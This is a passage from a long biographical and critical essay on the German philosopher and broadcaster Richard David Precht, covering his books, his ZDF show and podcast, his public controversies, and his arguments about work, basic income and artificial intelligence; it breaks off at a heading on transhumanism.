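# Richard David Precht: career of a German philosopher, author and broadcaster, and his turn to artificial intelligence

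## Doctorate, journalism and the 2007 bestseller (1964 to 2010)

Richard David Precht (born in Solingen in 1964) is a German author and broadcaster who writes about philosophy for people who have never studied it. In recent years he has focused mainly on digitalisation and artificial intelligence. He reaches a large German-speaking public through books, television and a podcast. The author's note in his *Freiheit für alle* lists a podcast with the talk-show host Markus Lanz and, since 2012, a philosophy show on ZDF, one of Germany's two national public television broadcasters. His books often reach the bestseller list of the news magazine Der Spiegel, the usual measure of a bestseller in Germany. He has also taught as an honorary professor (Honorarprofessor), a German title, without a salaried chair, for someone who teaches at a university alongside another main occupation. Kirschfeld (2020),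 in *Das schiefe Bild des Richard David Precht*, attacked Precht's account of AI research partly because he thought it strengthened critical currents at a time of growing hostility to science.

### Studies in Cologne

In the introduction to his best-known book, *Wer bin ich*, Precht (2007) describes how he came to philosophy. He recalls the summer of 1985 on a beach on the Greek island of Naxos, where he and another young German argued over a battered paperback of Plato, above all over Socrates' speech in his own defence. After civilian service as a parish helper, he enrolled at the University of Cologne to study philosophy, German studies and art history.

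The philosophy professors at Cologne disappointed Precht. He had expected people like Theodor Adorno or Jean-Paul Sartre, who lived as boldly as they thought, but found "boring older gentlemen in brown or blue bus-driver suits". One of them taught him to ask why and to build an argument so that each step rests on the one before. But Precht saw little point in staying, because he thought academics wrote for other academics, who read them mostly to disagree. He also thought the subject's borders were unnatural. His professors explained consciousness with Kant and Hegel while the medical faculty, 800 metres away, ran revealing experiments with brain-damaged patients, and neither side knew the other's names.

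He took his doctorate in 1994, in German studies rather than philosophy. His thesis, whose title translates roughly as "The Gliding Logic of the Soul", is about aesthetic self-reflexivity in *The Man Without Qualities*, Robert Musil's unfinished novel about Austria on the eve of the First World War. It examines how the novel reflects on itself as a work of art. According to Leuphana University's *R. D. Precht appointed Honorary Professor*, Precht analysed the book's "main causal structures", which probably means how it produces its effects.

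Meanwhile he worked at the university as a research assistant on a cognitive science project. Leuphana University dates the post from 1991 to 1995, but his speakers' agency, ReferentenAgentur Bertelsmann, says in *Richard David Precht* that he started in 1992. Frankfurter Buchmesse's *Richard David Precht* describes the work as cognitive psychology in the department of school education. The introduction to his 2007 book does not mention the project, though it may have contributed to his later interest in brain research.

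### Journalism and the early books

From 1995 Precht made his living as a journalist, writing about culture, philosophy and ethics for most of the large national newspapers, including the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung and Die Zeit. In 1997 an Arthur F. Burns fellowship, part of an exchange scheme for young journalists, took him to the Chicago Tribune. He wrote a column for the literary magazine Literaturen from 2002 to 2004, and from 2005 to 2008 he worked as a freelancer presenting *Tageszeichen*, a programme of the regional public broadcaster WDR. In 2000 or 2001 (biographies differ), he won a prize for journalism on biomedicine. He returned to the subject in the book that made him famous, which has chapters on cloning, reproductive medicine and the ethics of brain research.

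Precht's first book for a general public, *Noahs Erbe* ("Noah's Legacy", 1997), is the most relevant to his later work. Subtitled "On the Rights of Animals and the Limits of the Human", it asks what people owe to other animals and calls for a change in how society treats them, based on what he calls an ethics of not-knowing. Roughly, this means that because people cannot know what goes on inside another creature, they should treat it with care rather than do as they please. He still held this view in 2007, when he described the skeleton of an early human ancestor whose brain was about as large as a chimpanzee's and wrote that nobody could say what had gone on in that brain. He also remained interested in where the human begins and ends, and years later he returned to the question through artificial intelligence.

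Precht wrote the detective story *Das Schiff im Noor* (1999) with his brother Georg Jonathan. It is set on a Danish island, where the French philosopher Michel Foucault appears disguised as a conservator. Precht's novel *Die Kosmonauten* (2002) follows a young couple in Berlin just after reunification. His memoir *Lenin kam nur bis Lüdenscheid* (2005), about a childhood on the far left of West Germany, received good reviews and became a film in 2008.

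### *Wer bin ich – und wenn ja, wie viele?*

Precht first became widely known through a book whose title means "Who am I – and if so, how many?" It began as a plan for an introduction to philosophy for young people, but the publisher Goldmann released it for general readers in September 2007, at 400 pages and a price of 14.95 euros.

In the introduction, Precht says that the existing books included collections of logical puzzles and useful guides to single philosophers, but lacked a systematic interest in the large questions. He found that the books that promised it were mostly dry accounts of one school or -ism after another. He also holds that nobody can write an "honest" history of philosophy, because any such history has to leave out too much of what makes the real thing true and whole. He therefore drops chronology and borrows his plan from Immanuel Kant, who sorted the great questions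 of humanity into four: What can I know? What ought I to do? What may I hope? What is the human being? Precht leaves out the fourth because he thinks the first three explain it well enough.

The remaining three form the parts of the book, which have 34 chapters in total. Nine chapters deal with knowledge, under which Precht covers truth, the brain, the self, feelings, the unconscious, memory and language. Sixteen deal with morality. Precht first asks where morality comes from and whether it is inborn, then discusses specific cases, including abortion, assisted dying, eating animals, the treatment of great apes, cloning and reproductive medicine. The last nine are about God, love, freedom, property, justice, happiness and the meaning of life.

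Philosophy has a different role in each part of the book. Precht thinks the main work on knowledge has passed to brain research, and philosophers now act more as consultants who help brain researchers understand themselves. Philosophy shares the study of morality's origins with psychology and behavioural research. He returns only the practical cases to philosophers, because these are decided by norms and arguments, not brain scans. This is a stronger claim than the light tone suggests, since it gives the sciences authority over what people are but not over what they should do.

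The tone is still light, and the book is occasionally slightly inaccurate. Precht introduces the physicist Ernst Mach, Nietzsche, the brain researcher Santiago Ramón y Cajal and Sigmund Freud as forerunners of modern thought and marvels that only sixteen years separate them. By his own dates, 1838 for Mach and 1856 for Freud, the gap is eighteen years, and the error remains in the revised edition of 2024. Most chapters are tied to a place. The title comes from a night when Precht and his friend, the writer Guy Helminger, had both drunk too much. Precht asked Helminger whether he was all right, and Helminger declaimed the line in the middle of a street.

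The opening chapter, "Clever Animals in Space", shows how Precht works. It is about the question "What is truth?" and is set in Sils Maria, the Swiss village where Nietzsche spent many summers. Precht starts with a long quotation instead of an argument. It comes from an 1873 essay in which Nietzsche imagined a star where clever animals invented knowledge, but the star soon froze and the animals had to die. Precht then spends several pages on Nietzsche's life, describing the pastor's son, the Basel professor with a ruined reputation, the migraines, and the defiant moustache on a soft face. He introduces Charles Darwin and his book on human descent halfway through.

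Precht then argues that Western philosophers mostly took it for granted that human thinking was universal thinking. To be sure of that, he says, they had to suppose that God had given people an excellent apparatus for knowing. Without God, the apparatus is a product of nature and imperfect like everything else in nature. It developed in the struggle to survive, where "What is best for me?" counted for more than "What is true?". It also depends on the limited human senses. For a fully objective view, people would need the eyes of an eagle, the nose of a bear and the organ with which fish feel movement in the water. He illustrates the point with a joke about a father fish in an aquarium, who tells his son that the world is a big box full of water. Precht concludes that humans cannot have objective knowledge in the strict sense, and asks whether that is so bad. Since all knowledge happens in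 a vertebrate's brain, he begins with the brain in the next chapter.

This is clear and pleasant to read, and it gives a beginner a real philosophical position. A trained reader will object that if evolution shaped human minds for survival and not for truth, it also shaped the minds that worked out the theory of evolution that way, and Precht relies on that theory without asking how far he may trust it. He also states, without explaining why, that measuring instruments make no difference, although they detect much that human senses miss. He is more careful in the next chapter, where he reports that the brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size within about three million years and that life on the savanna does not explain this growth. He quotes the brain researcher Gerhard Roth, who thinks humans got their large cortex "for free", and admits that this makes the tidy account of adaptation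 in chapter one much less certain.

### How the book sold and what its critics said

Precht's book took some months to succeed. Elke Heidenreich, a writer whose ZDF programme *Lesen!* could turn a book into a bestseller, recommended it, and it then seems to have spread by word of mouth. Berke (2008) noted in *Die Deutschen bleiben auf Sinnsuche* that by June 2008 it had replaced the comedian Hape Kerkeling's account of his pilgrimage at the top of the non-fiction list, where Kerkeling's book had seemed permanent. Precht's book spent sixteen weeks of 2008 at number one on the Spiegel bestseller list, was that year's best-selling hardcover non-fiction title, and stayed on the list until October 2012. It sold more than a million copies. The number of languages it had been translated into rose from 23, according to Penguin Random House's blurb for the English edition, to 32 in the profile *Hard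 Times for the Ego* (2012) and more than forty by 2024.

That last figure comes from Precht's foreword to the expanded edition of *Wer bin ich und wenn ja, wie viele?*, where he also calls it the most successful philosophical book by any German-language author in at least fifty years. Precht is not a neutral source, but the academic philosopher Matthias Warkus, who is largely critical of the book, also ranks it as the most successful work of popular philosophy from Germany.

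Reviewers disagreed about the book. Berke praised Precht for testing every philosopher's ideas for their use in ordinary life, and for calling the great philosophers like witnesses, as people of flesh and blood who had merely thought a bit harder than others. He conceded that Precht sharpens some points but saw no loss of substance. In the science magazine Spektrum der Wissenschaft, Michael Springer compared finishing the book to the end of an evening with guests who take an interest in many things. Gustav Falke, in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, found that one learned nothing from it. That must depend on the reader, since someone who had already read Nietzsche would learn little from the pages on Sils Maria, but Precht did not write them for such readers.

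Academic philosophers had a different complaint, about the bus-driver suits. Warkus (2023), in *„Bei euch geht es ja um was!“*, finds it odd to open a popular book on philosophy by disparaging university philosophy, when most German readers have not encountered the subject even at school. He criticizes the whole genre for this and uses Precht as the model case. He also sees a second contradiction: popular philosophers insist that philosophy must guide a life and be more than a stock of knowledge, but they often pass on history and biography. The chapter on truth fits this criticism fairly well, since it gives about as much space to Nietzsche's life as to the argument. Drawing on years of writing columns and giving short public talks, Warkus recommends explaining one idea properly and trusting that people will find it interesting. He reports that audiences are pleasantly surprised when a philosopher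 argues for something at all.

Precht also has an academic defender, Osmanović (2017), whose *Peter Sloterdijk und Richard David Precht* answers critics who accuse so-called media intellectuals of vanity and of chasing the news. Osmanović argues that Émile Zola also drew attention to himself when he defended Captain Dreyfus, and that anyone who wants to change public opinion has to use the media of the day. This seems right as far as it goes. He also argues that Precht cannot have been following fashion in 2007, because he wrote about God, morality and how to live when there was no public debate on them. This argument is weaker, since the book did fit the mood of the time, whether or not Precht meant it to. In the foreword of 2024, Precht himself writes that questions about the self, happiness and meaning mattered much more then than they do now, and that brain research dominated the arts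 pages.

In the same foreword, Precht says that little of interest has followed from some of the bold announcements about free will and the imminent decoding of the brain, and that artificial intelligence has since replaced brain research in public debate. He added chapters on AI, the climate and work and, by his account, touched up the rest in places.

### The books of 2009 and 2010

Two more bestsellers followed quickly, and both again combined biology with philosophy and psychology. In *Liebe. Ein unordentliches Gefühl* ("Love: A Disorderly Feeling", 2009), Precht argues against deriving love from sex. He thinks love is rooted in the bond between child and parents, and that adults look to a partner for the closeness they had or wanted as children, projecting old needs onto them. The book was on the Spiegel list from March to December 2009.

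*Die Kunst, kein Egoist zu sein* ("The Art of Not Being an Egoist", 2010) is the more political of the two. Precht first argues that people have a strong need to be at peace with themselves and to think well of themselves. He then describes the tricks they use to manage this while behaving badly, such as repressing what they have done, comparing themselves with someone worse, or deciding that the matter is not their responsibility. In the last part, on German society, he blames politicians for giving up on setting rules for the economy and calls for more civic engagement and new ways for citizens to take part in government.

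## Professorships, television and podcast (2011 to 2026)

Precht was already arguing about politics in the press when *Die Kunst, kein Egoist zu sein* came out. In Der Spiegel in 2009, he attacked Germany's military mission in Afghanistan. A year later he joined the dispute over Thilo Sarrazin, a former Berlin finance minister whose bestseller blamed Muslim immigrants for much of what he saw as Germany's decline. Precht thought the accusations distracted people from the widening gap between rich and poor. In December 2010 he became co-publisher of agora42, a magazine on economics and philosophy, and called it a social fiasco that economists and philosophers took so little interest in each other's subjects. This work was occasional, but over the next ten years he acquired permanent platforms in higher education, on television and in podcasting.

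### Honorary professor in Lüneburg and Berlin

In the summer of 2011, Leuphana University in Lüneburg, northern Germany, made Precht an honorary professor of philosophy. He had worked with the university since the winter of 2009, when he helped plan a lecture series on the nature of the mind and publicly debated the quarrel between philosophers and neuroscientists. In 2011 he returned for a discussion about love, which, like the mind, was a subject of his bestsellers.

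Sascha Spoun, the president of Leuphana University, called Precht "an expert in the field of science transfer", academic jargon for conveying research to outsiders. Spoun thought this made Precht especially suited to introducing students to philosophical questions, and said that his interest in the borders between philosophy, ethics and biology would complement the existing courses. He did not credit Precht with original research, which Leuphana had other people to do, including professors of theoretical and practical philosophy. The university had launched its first philosophy minor only the winter before, so a famous lecturer probably also helped to attract students.

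Precht was to lecture to undergraduates and graduate students from the following winter. He could now call himself a professor, though he had earlier made fun of professors in bus-driver suits. He said a philosopher should not only pass on specialist knowledge but also help educate young people who have ideas of their own and can work in politics, the media, science or business. This is roughly the education he had missed in Cologne.

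In a public debate in Lüneburg in January 2017, Precht discussed the need for utopias with the philosopher Dieter Thomä. According to Leuphana's *Wir brauchen Utopien* (2017), he said business owners were telling him they would have to dismiss three quarters of their staff within ten years, partly because of 3D printers and self-driving cars. He had nothing against the inventions themselves, but concluded that under present conditions "the patient" would die. Those ten years are nearly over, and Germany has not seen job losses on that scale. The forecasts were other people's, but Precht drew a large conclusion from them and soon made the future of work a main subject of his books.

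He also became honorary professor of philosophy and aesthetics at the Hanns Eisler School of Music in Berlin. His doctorate, which was on a novel, suits this post better than it suited the one in Lüneburg.

### *Precht* on ZDF

ZDF broadcast the first episode of *Precht* on 2 September 2012. In each episode, Precht talks to one guest for 45 minutes in a dark Berlin studio without an audience. The director is Gero von Boehm, whose company, interscience film, makes the programme for ZDF. The company's description of the programme, also titled *Precht*, says that each episode deals with one precise, topical question. It adds that Precht wants to connect philosophy with other disciplines and so return it to its real function of understanding people's everyday problems and looking for solutions.

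The show appears about six times a year, on Sundays, and Precht had made 51 episodes by October 2020. Very few of his guests in that period were philosophers. One was the Catholic thinker Robert Spaemann, who discussed with him in 2012 whether people may eat animals. More often he invited politicians, such as Jean-Claude Juncker on public debt, Sahra Wagenknecht on left-wing utopias and Robert Habeck on capitalism and democracy. He also invited social scientists, novelists and journalists, and a few episodes dealt with digital subjects. In *Wer bin ich* he had described philosophers as consultants to brain researchers, and on television he took much the same role with his guests, asking what followed from their knowledge of their fields.

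In 2013 Precht and two other winners received the German Television Prize for special achievements. ZDF has nevertheless kept the show in a late-night slot. The episode of 26 October 2025, on social inequality with the political scientist Martyna Linartas, started at 11:40 p.m. The cultural channel 3sat also broadcasts repeats, and ZDF offers some conversations in English, including *The Multipolar World*, with the writer Pankaj Mishra, and *Clash of Identities*, in which Precht and the Israeli philosopher Omri Boehm discuss Israel's judicial reform.

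The show was still running in late 2026. ZDF's *Precht* describes the show's topics as ranging from the concept of freedom to the financial crisis, but that autumn the subject was mostly the state of democracy. In September, ZDF announced a conversation with the political scientist Veith Selk about falling support for liberal democracy around the world (*Precht im ZDF*, 2026). A November press release, also titled *Precht im ZDF* (2026), announced an episode with the historian Philipp Blom on whether the Enlightenment is ending.

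### The school book of 2013

Precht devoted the first episode to schools. His guest was the neurobiologist Gerald Hüther, and the title was a question about whether learning makes people stupid. Seven months later, in April 2013, Goldmann published Precht's book on the same subject, *Anna, die Schule und der liebe Gott* ("Anna, School and the Good Lord"). In the subtitle, Precht accuses the education system of betraying "our children".

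Two years earlier, Precht had explained philosophy to children in *Warum gibt es alles und nicht nichts?* ("Why Is There Everything and Not Nothing?", 2011), which takes the form of a tour of Berlin. The first half of the school book describes an "education catastrophe", and the second calls for an "education revolution", for which Precht sets out ten principles. Above all, he thinks schools should protect children's own wish to learn. Pupils would therefore work at their own pace, largely in projects that mix age groups, instead of changing subject every 45 minutes. Teachers would replace grades with a personal assessment of each child's progress. Large schools would split into smaller "learning houses" so that pupils and teachers know one another. Schools would run all day and children would do all their learning there, because Precht considers homework and private tutoring unfair to children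 whose parents cannot help or pay.

To support the diagnosis, he cites studies by the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that runs the PISA school tests, and writes that Germany has one of the worst education systems in the industrial world. That overstates the problem. In the 2009 PISA tests, the latest he could have used, German fifteen-year-olds scored about average in reading and above average in mathematics and science. His criticism of inequality had better support, because the same tests showed that German pupils' results depended heavily on their parents' background.

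Most reviewers disliked the book. In Die Welt, Peter Praschl accepted its diagnosis but found nothing original in it and called the book a 352-page annoyance. Jürgen Kaube wrote in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung that almost all its theses were long established and that Precht gave very few arguments for them. The regional Oberhessische Presse called Precht a self-appointed saviour who sold old ideas as a sensation. But Katja Weise of the public broadcaster NDR praised his ideas, and Uwe Wittstock of the magazine Focus named it one of the best books of the year.

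The complaint about originality matters more for Precht's school reforms than it did for his 2007 beginner's guide, which was supposed to contain other people's ideas. Someone who wants to rebuild a whole country's schools has to show that the new ones would work better. Still, if specialists had agreed on these reforms for years and schools had hardly changed, a bestselling author could do some good by repeating them.

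### *Lanz + Precht*

Since 31 August 2021, Precht has published a podcast with ZDF and Markus Lanz, who presents a late-night talk show on the channel. A new episode comes out every Friday. Lanz and Precht (2021) describe the podcast in *LANZ & PRECHT* as an exchange between two people who are fond of each other but do not always agree. Lanz often talks about what he has seen as a reporter. In April 2025, for example, he discussed a filming trip to Syria, four months after the fall of Bashar al-Assad.

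Precht has about two months between television episodes to prepare a single question, which he discusses with an expert. On the podcast *Lanz+Precht*, he comments every week on whatever is in the news, usually with nobody present who knows the subject better than he does. ZDF advertises the podcast as "informative, inspiring, controversial".

The Jewish news agency JTA's *Popular German author says Orthodox Jews don’t work except for ‘diamond trading’* ranks the podcast among the most popular in Germany. Newspapers also turn single remarks from it into articles. Reucher's *Richard David Precht jubelt bei Markus Lanz über AfD-Forderung* (2026), published on 21 August, reports on an episode about the far-right party AfD's programme for the state election in Saxony-Anhalt. In the headline, Precht cheers one of the party's demands, but according to the summary below it, he and Lanz criticised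 much of the programme and approved of some points. In November, after the German parliament had passed a reform of the intelligence services, Precht worried about their new powers and drew a comparison with communist East Germany. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Precht warnt im Podcast vor Geheimdienst-Reform* (2026) used the comparison as its headline. Both newspapers filed these stories under celebrity news.

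Lanz and Precht also appear together on stage. In early November 2026, they spoke in Fellbach, near Stuttgart, about a political centre too paralysed to carry out reforms (Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen, *Lanz & Precht in Fellbach über die Lähmung der „politischen Mitte“ im Reformstau*, 2026).

### Ukraine and the news media in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In early March Precht said several times that Ukraine could not win the war. He said it had a right to defend itself but should also have the wisdom to know when to surrender. Many people in Germany found this outrageous. In April the Neue Zürcher Zeitung, a Swiss daily, published an article on how he had become Germany's "national psychologist", and wrote in the headline that there was no escaping him.

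His view was consistent with his earlier opposition to the Afghanistan mission, and it is not absurd in principle, since further fighting kills people and gains nothing if a country is certain to lose. But the argument depends on the forecast being right, and Russian troops gave up their advance on Kyiv within weeks. Surrender also has victims, as the killing of civilians in occupied Bucha showed that spring, and Precht's argument leaves them out. One can also ask whether a German commentator is in a position to tell Ukrainians when to give up.

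At the end of June, Precht signed an open letter in Die Zeit calling for a ceasefire. Other signatories included the novelist Juli Zeh and the social psychologist Harald Welzer, both former guests on his show. The signatories wrote that negotiations did not mean dictating surrender to Ukraine. This was in effect Precht's answer to his critics, and it was much weaker than what he had said in March.

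By then he and Welzer were working on a book about journalists, *Die vierte Gewalt* ("The Fourth Estate"), which appeared in September 2022 with the subtitle "How majority opinion is made, even when it isn't one". Using the war in Ukraine as their main example, they argued that the leading newspapers and broadcasters had pressed almost unanimously for sending heavy weapons there, although the public was divided. In their account, journalists watch one another, increasingly on Twitter, and adjust their opinions until they all hold much the same ones. They did not claim that the government or anyone else steered the press.

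Journalists reacted angrily. When Precht and Welzer presented the book on Lanz's talk show, Melanie Amann of Der Spiegel and Robin Alexander of Die Welt disputed their account of how newsrooms work. Reviewers objected that the book offered little systematic evidence, and some found it odd that two men who were constantly in the media complained about a narrow range of opinion. Precht and Welzer replied that they were defending good journalism against the profession's bad habits, and that the indignation rather supported their case.

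The angry reviews don't confirm the thesis, because journalists would presumably be just as angry about a false accusation. Precht and Welzer had a point about public opinion, since polls in the spring of 2022 showed Germans split almost evenly over heavy weapons. But commentators don't have to divide in the same proportions as their readers. To show that commentators had copied one another, Precht and Welzer would have had to rule out the simpler explanation that most of them looked at the invasion and reached the same conclusion separately.

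### The remark of October 2023

The podcast episode of 12 October 2023 was about the war between Israel and Hamas, which had begun five days earlier. In it, Precht said that Judaism forbids Orthodox Jews to work, "except for a few things like diamond trading and a few financial transactions". Lanz agreed at once, saying "correct" and "accurate".

Judaism has no such ban. Precht may have been thinking of the many ultra-Orthodox men in Israel who study religious texts full time instead of taking a job, but this does not explain his mention of diamonds and finance. That comes from an old stereotype about Jews and money, which JTA traces to medieval laws that barred Jews from certain trades.

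On Saturday, 14 October, the Israeli embassy in Berlin wrote that people who know nothing about Judaism should say nothing about it rather than repeat "ancient anti-Semitic conspiracy theories". The German-Israeli Society said Lanz and Precht had reached "a new low". After the protests, ZDF cut the passage and wrote that the podcast had shortened complex connections in a way that could mislead listeners.

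The episode now opened with Precht's apology. Speaking for both of them, he said they greatly regretted the wording that had caused offence, and that the comment "wasn't even remotely meant the way it was understood". Moritz Post of the Frankfurter Rundschau did not accept this as an apology, because he thought Precht regretted only that other people had misunderstood. Post agreed that people may criticise religion, but not with discriminatory clichés.

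Post has the stronger argument. Nothing else about the episode suggests that Precht meant to attack Jews, and he is entitled to say so. But the problem was that his sentence was false, and neither he nor ZDF says that plainly in the statements JTA quotes. Others also share responsibility for the mistake. Lanz and Precht credit two editors of their own and two at ZDF in *Lanz + Precht*, and if the team was similar in 2023, several people could have stopped the remark before it went out.

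On 23 October Die Zeit reported that Precht was giving up the honorary professorship he had held for twelve years at Leuphana University in Lüneburg. The timing makes it very likely that the remark was the reason. As recently as that spring, the university's *Conference Week 2023* (2023) had listed him among the prominent guests at an event for all first-semester students.

Precht kept his other positions. According to the St. Gallen Symposium's *Prof. Richard David Precht*, a speaker biography written after he left Lüneburg, he remains honorary professor at the Hanns Eisler School of Music. ReferentenAgentur Bertelsmann also lists that title and no longer mentions Leuphana. ZDF continued the television show and the podcast.

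## Books on digitalisation and artificial intelligence (2018 to 2022)

Precht first took up digital technology in his work on his television show. In an April 2013 episode on the "tuned" human being, he asked Juli Zeh how perfect people want to be. In June, within weeks of Edward Snowden's first disclosures about mass surveillance, he and Marina Weisband of the Pirate Party discussed the end of secrets. In autumn 2014 he made two episodes in a row on digital topics, one about who controls the large data companies and one, on 19 October, about whether the internet destroys jobs. He first devoted an episode to artificial intelligence on 20 October 2019, with Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks.

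By then the question about jobs had already led to a book. Early in 2017, around the time of his debate on utopias in Lüneburg, Precht and the Munich computer scientist Manfred Broy published an essay in Die Zeit called "Daten essen Seele auf" ("Data Eat the Soul"). It began with Musil, the subject of Precht's doctorate, who had asked what machines and mathematics do to people's inner lives. Precht and Broy then wrote that about half of existing jobs in the Western world might disappear by 2030, and that nobody was offering an attractive picture of the society that would follow.

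Werner Meixner, also a computer scientist in Munich, went through the essay passage by passage in an open letter of February 2017, *Leserbrief zum Artikel „Daten essen Seele auf“*. He objected that people with money and power, not "digitalisation", install particular technologies for their own ends, and he thought Precht and Broy lacked the courage to name them. He argued, for example, that the internet makes it possible to abolish cash, but that whether a country does so depends on political and financial interests. This is a fair criticism of how the essay reads, although Precht and Broy did end by calling success or failure a political question.

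### *Jäger, Hirten, Kritiker* and the basic income

In *Jäger, Hirten, Kritiker* ("Hunters, Herdsmen, Critics"), Precht (2018) set out a "utopia for the digital society". The title comes from *The German Ideology*, which Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 and 1846. They imagined a communist society without fixed occupations, in which a person could hunt in the morning, fish in the afternoon, herd cattle in the evening and criticise after dinner, without ever becoming a hunter, fisherman, herdsman or critic. Marx thought common control of production would make such a life possible, whereas Precht expects machines to do the work and would keep the financial markets, at least as a source of tax revenue.

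Precht had already made most of this argument in his essay with Broy. Earlier industrial revolutions, they wrote, changed the machines that produce goods, but this one changes the machines that process information, so it also threatens office jobs in banks and insurance companies. They acknowledged the usual objection, which they took from the economist Robert Solow, that technical progress has always created more jobs than it destroyed, but answered that this is not a law of nature. If they are right, the welfare state is in trouble, because it depends on most people working, and workers may become a minority. People would also lose what they measure their own worth by. Precht and Broy thought people could learn to do without it, since the idea that a person's value depends on paid work goes back only to seventeenth-century England.

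Precht therefore wants a basic income, a regular state payment to everyone without a means test or a duty to work. He presents the end of the achievement society as a chance for people to live more fulfilled and self-determined lives. In the essay, he and Broy had been uneasy about the idea, and asked whether society really wanted to brand some people as superfluous and keep them quiet with a subsistence minimum. A year later, he responded to this concern by proposing a generous payment. Schmid (2020), in *Grundeinkommen kontrovers*, a review of a 2018 volume of essays for and against basic income, reports that Precht asked for at least 1,500 euros a month. The economist Thomas Straubhaar, who supports a basic income in the same volume, would pay at most 12,000 euros a year (1,000 a month).

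Precht admits that his version of a basic income would cost more than three times the federal budget. He suggests a very small tax on all financial transactions and calls the financing "the smallest problem", but it is a large one. Paying 83 million residents 1,500 euros a month would cost about 1.5 trillion euros a year, more than 40 per cent of Germany's economic output at the time. Savings on existing benefits could cover part of this. But a transaction tax also reduces the number of transactions, and when Sweden taxed share trading in the 1980s, much of the trading moved to London.

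Other contributors to the volume doubted the idea of a basic income. The economist Heinz-Josef Bontrup called it an attack on the principle of the welfare state and preferred shorter working hours and redistribution. Ralf Krämer feared that employers would treat the payment as a wage subsidy. Christoph Butterwegge, one of the editors, did not believe that it would close the gap between rich and poor. Schmid agrees with the sociologist Georg Vobruba that demanding a basic income can be a relief because it lets people stay in the intact world of norms, especially when they offer no proper plan to finance it.

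The sociologist Armin Nassehi reviewed *Jäger, Hirten, Kritiker* in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung. The two were due to discuss Precht's theses in Lüneburg on 1 February 2019, but the university had to cancel because of illness (Zühlsdorff 2019, *Precht und Nassehi diskutieren über Digitalisierung*). In his book *Muster* ("Patterns"), published later that year, Nassehi asks which problem digitalisation solves. He answers that modern societies were already full of regularities that statisticians had been looking for since the nineteenth century and that computers are good at finding. On this view, digital technology suits modern society very well, and Precht's idea of a great break with the past looks doubtful.

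### *Freiheit für alle* (2022)

In *Freiheit für alle* ("Freedom for All"), Precht returned to the subject at greater length. He contrasted economists who expect mass unemployment with those who see no cause for alarm, and asked whether anyone can calculate such an upheaval. He also examined the concept of work and argued that a society based on paid work is turning into a "Sinngesellschaft", a society in which people look above all for meaning.

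Precht defended an unconditional basic income on Lanz's talk show in April 2022 against the economist Monika Schnitzer, who advises the German government. Hartmann (2022) describes the exchange in *Die „Zukunft der Arbeit“*, a commentary from a basic income research institute in Freiburg. Precht said that modern wage labour mixes up drudgery with making something one can be proud of. He said a basic income would be an alternative to the compulsion to work, but not to work itself. Schnitzer replied that Germany already guarantees a minimum through unemployment and housing benefits, but expects people to look for a job in return. She argued that people would take an unconditional payment to mean that society expects nothing from them. She added that most people like going to work and get more from it than money.

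Hartmann thinks both sides rely on assumptions about human nature that nobody can prove until a whole country has tried the scheme. Trials have produced some evidence, though. In August 2018 Precht had invited Marjukka Turunen, who ran Finland's trial with 2,000 unemployed people, to a conference on utopias in Lüneburg, which Tiefgang's *Und wie ist das übermorgen?!* announced. The Finnish researchers later found that recipients worked slightly more than the comparison group. In a German trial from 2021 to 2024, people who received 1,200 euros a month kept working about as much as others. These results support Precht against Schnitzer only up to a point, because the participants knew the money would stop and nobody had to pay higher taxes for it.

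The new emphasis on freedom makes Precht's case less dependent on forecasts, because people can dislike being forced to work even when there are enough jobs for everyone. But the burden of letting people stop working still depends on how much of the work machines do. As long as society needs nurses and bricklayers, other people have to do the work of those who stop.

### *Künstliche Intelligenz und der Sinn des Lebens* (2020)

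The book that deals with AI directly, *Künstliche Intelligenz und der Sinn des Lebens* ("Artificial Intelligence and the Meaning of Life"), came between these two. Precht (2020) asks what AI does to people's picture of themselves, and warns in the foreword that he will not explain how it works or what it is good for. He wrote the essay in the winter after the Schmidhuber episode and added the foreword in April 2020, when he thought the coronavirus had woken the world from its technological slumber.

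Precht begins with a literary festival in Cologne in 2019, where he was asked whether the Earth could still be saved. He answered that he saw two great movements. In one, people give up economic growth and rediscover living nature as more than a resource, which sooner or later means overcoming capitalism. Anyone who does not want that, he said, must accept the other, which means overcoming the human being and seeking immortality on a data carrier outside the body. The audience grew restless, and Precht remarks that people in Cologne like being human.

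He then tells the history of computing alongside that of environmentalism. AI got its name at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, a few years before the biologist Barry Commoner denounced the medical damage from nuclear tests. People in the West were getting home computers while environmentalists were founding Green parties. Precht finds it astonishing that people hardly ever connected the two developments, and compares humanity to a madman who knows that his cellar is on fire and feverishly extends his attic.

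To connect them, he follows the devices from the mine to the rubbish heap. Children in Congo carry sacks of ore out of cobalt mines, and more than 150,000 tonnes of electronic waste from Germany end up in Ghana. He admits that AI helps Google cool its servers with less electricity, but says such savings count only if total consumption falls. This was a good point in 2020, when few German books on AI for general readers discussed energy at length. The choice he offered in Cologne is less convincing, because many people want neither to abolish capitalism nor to live on a hard disk, and he doesn't explain why they must end up with one or the other.

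#### Intelligence, understanding and meaning

In the paperback's short description, Precht grants that AI has something to do with intelligence, but hardly anything with understanding (Verstand) and nothing with reason (Vernunft). Roughly, understanding here means grasping what one is dealing with, and reason means judging what is worth doing. His example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. Precht writes that it had no idea what it was doing, could not explain it, and did not know what Go is, let alone why people play.

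Precht borrows his definition of intelligence from the psychologist Jean Piaget, who described it as what people use when they do not know what to do. Precht thinks logic plays a small part in this. People rely on feeling, intuition and values, and their goals are not fixed in advance. Computers work within limits set for them and cannot know what they know.

This is a fair description of AlphaGo, but it needs more argument as a claim about all computers, since a current language model can explain the rules of Go and give sensible reasons why people enjoy it. Precht could reply that the model only produces the right words, because it has never enjoyed anything. But on that view understanding requires having feelings, and no performance by a machine would count as evidence either way. He was more cautious about animals, for whom he had proposed his ethics of not-knowing in *Noahs Erbe*.

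Precht says the highest value in a human life is each person's own sense of meaning, which is far more than a sum of happy moments. People tell themselves a story of their lives, and their actions make sense to them within it. A device that supplied one pleasant moment after another would therefore miss what matters most. The American philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar point in 1974 with an imaginary machine that gives people any experience they like. Most readers would not want to spend their lives plugged into it.

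#### Transhumanism and superintelligence

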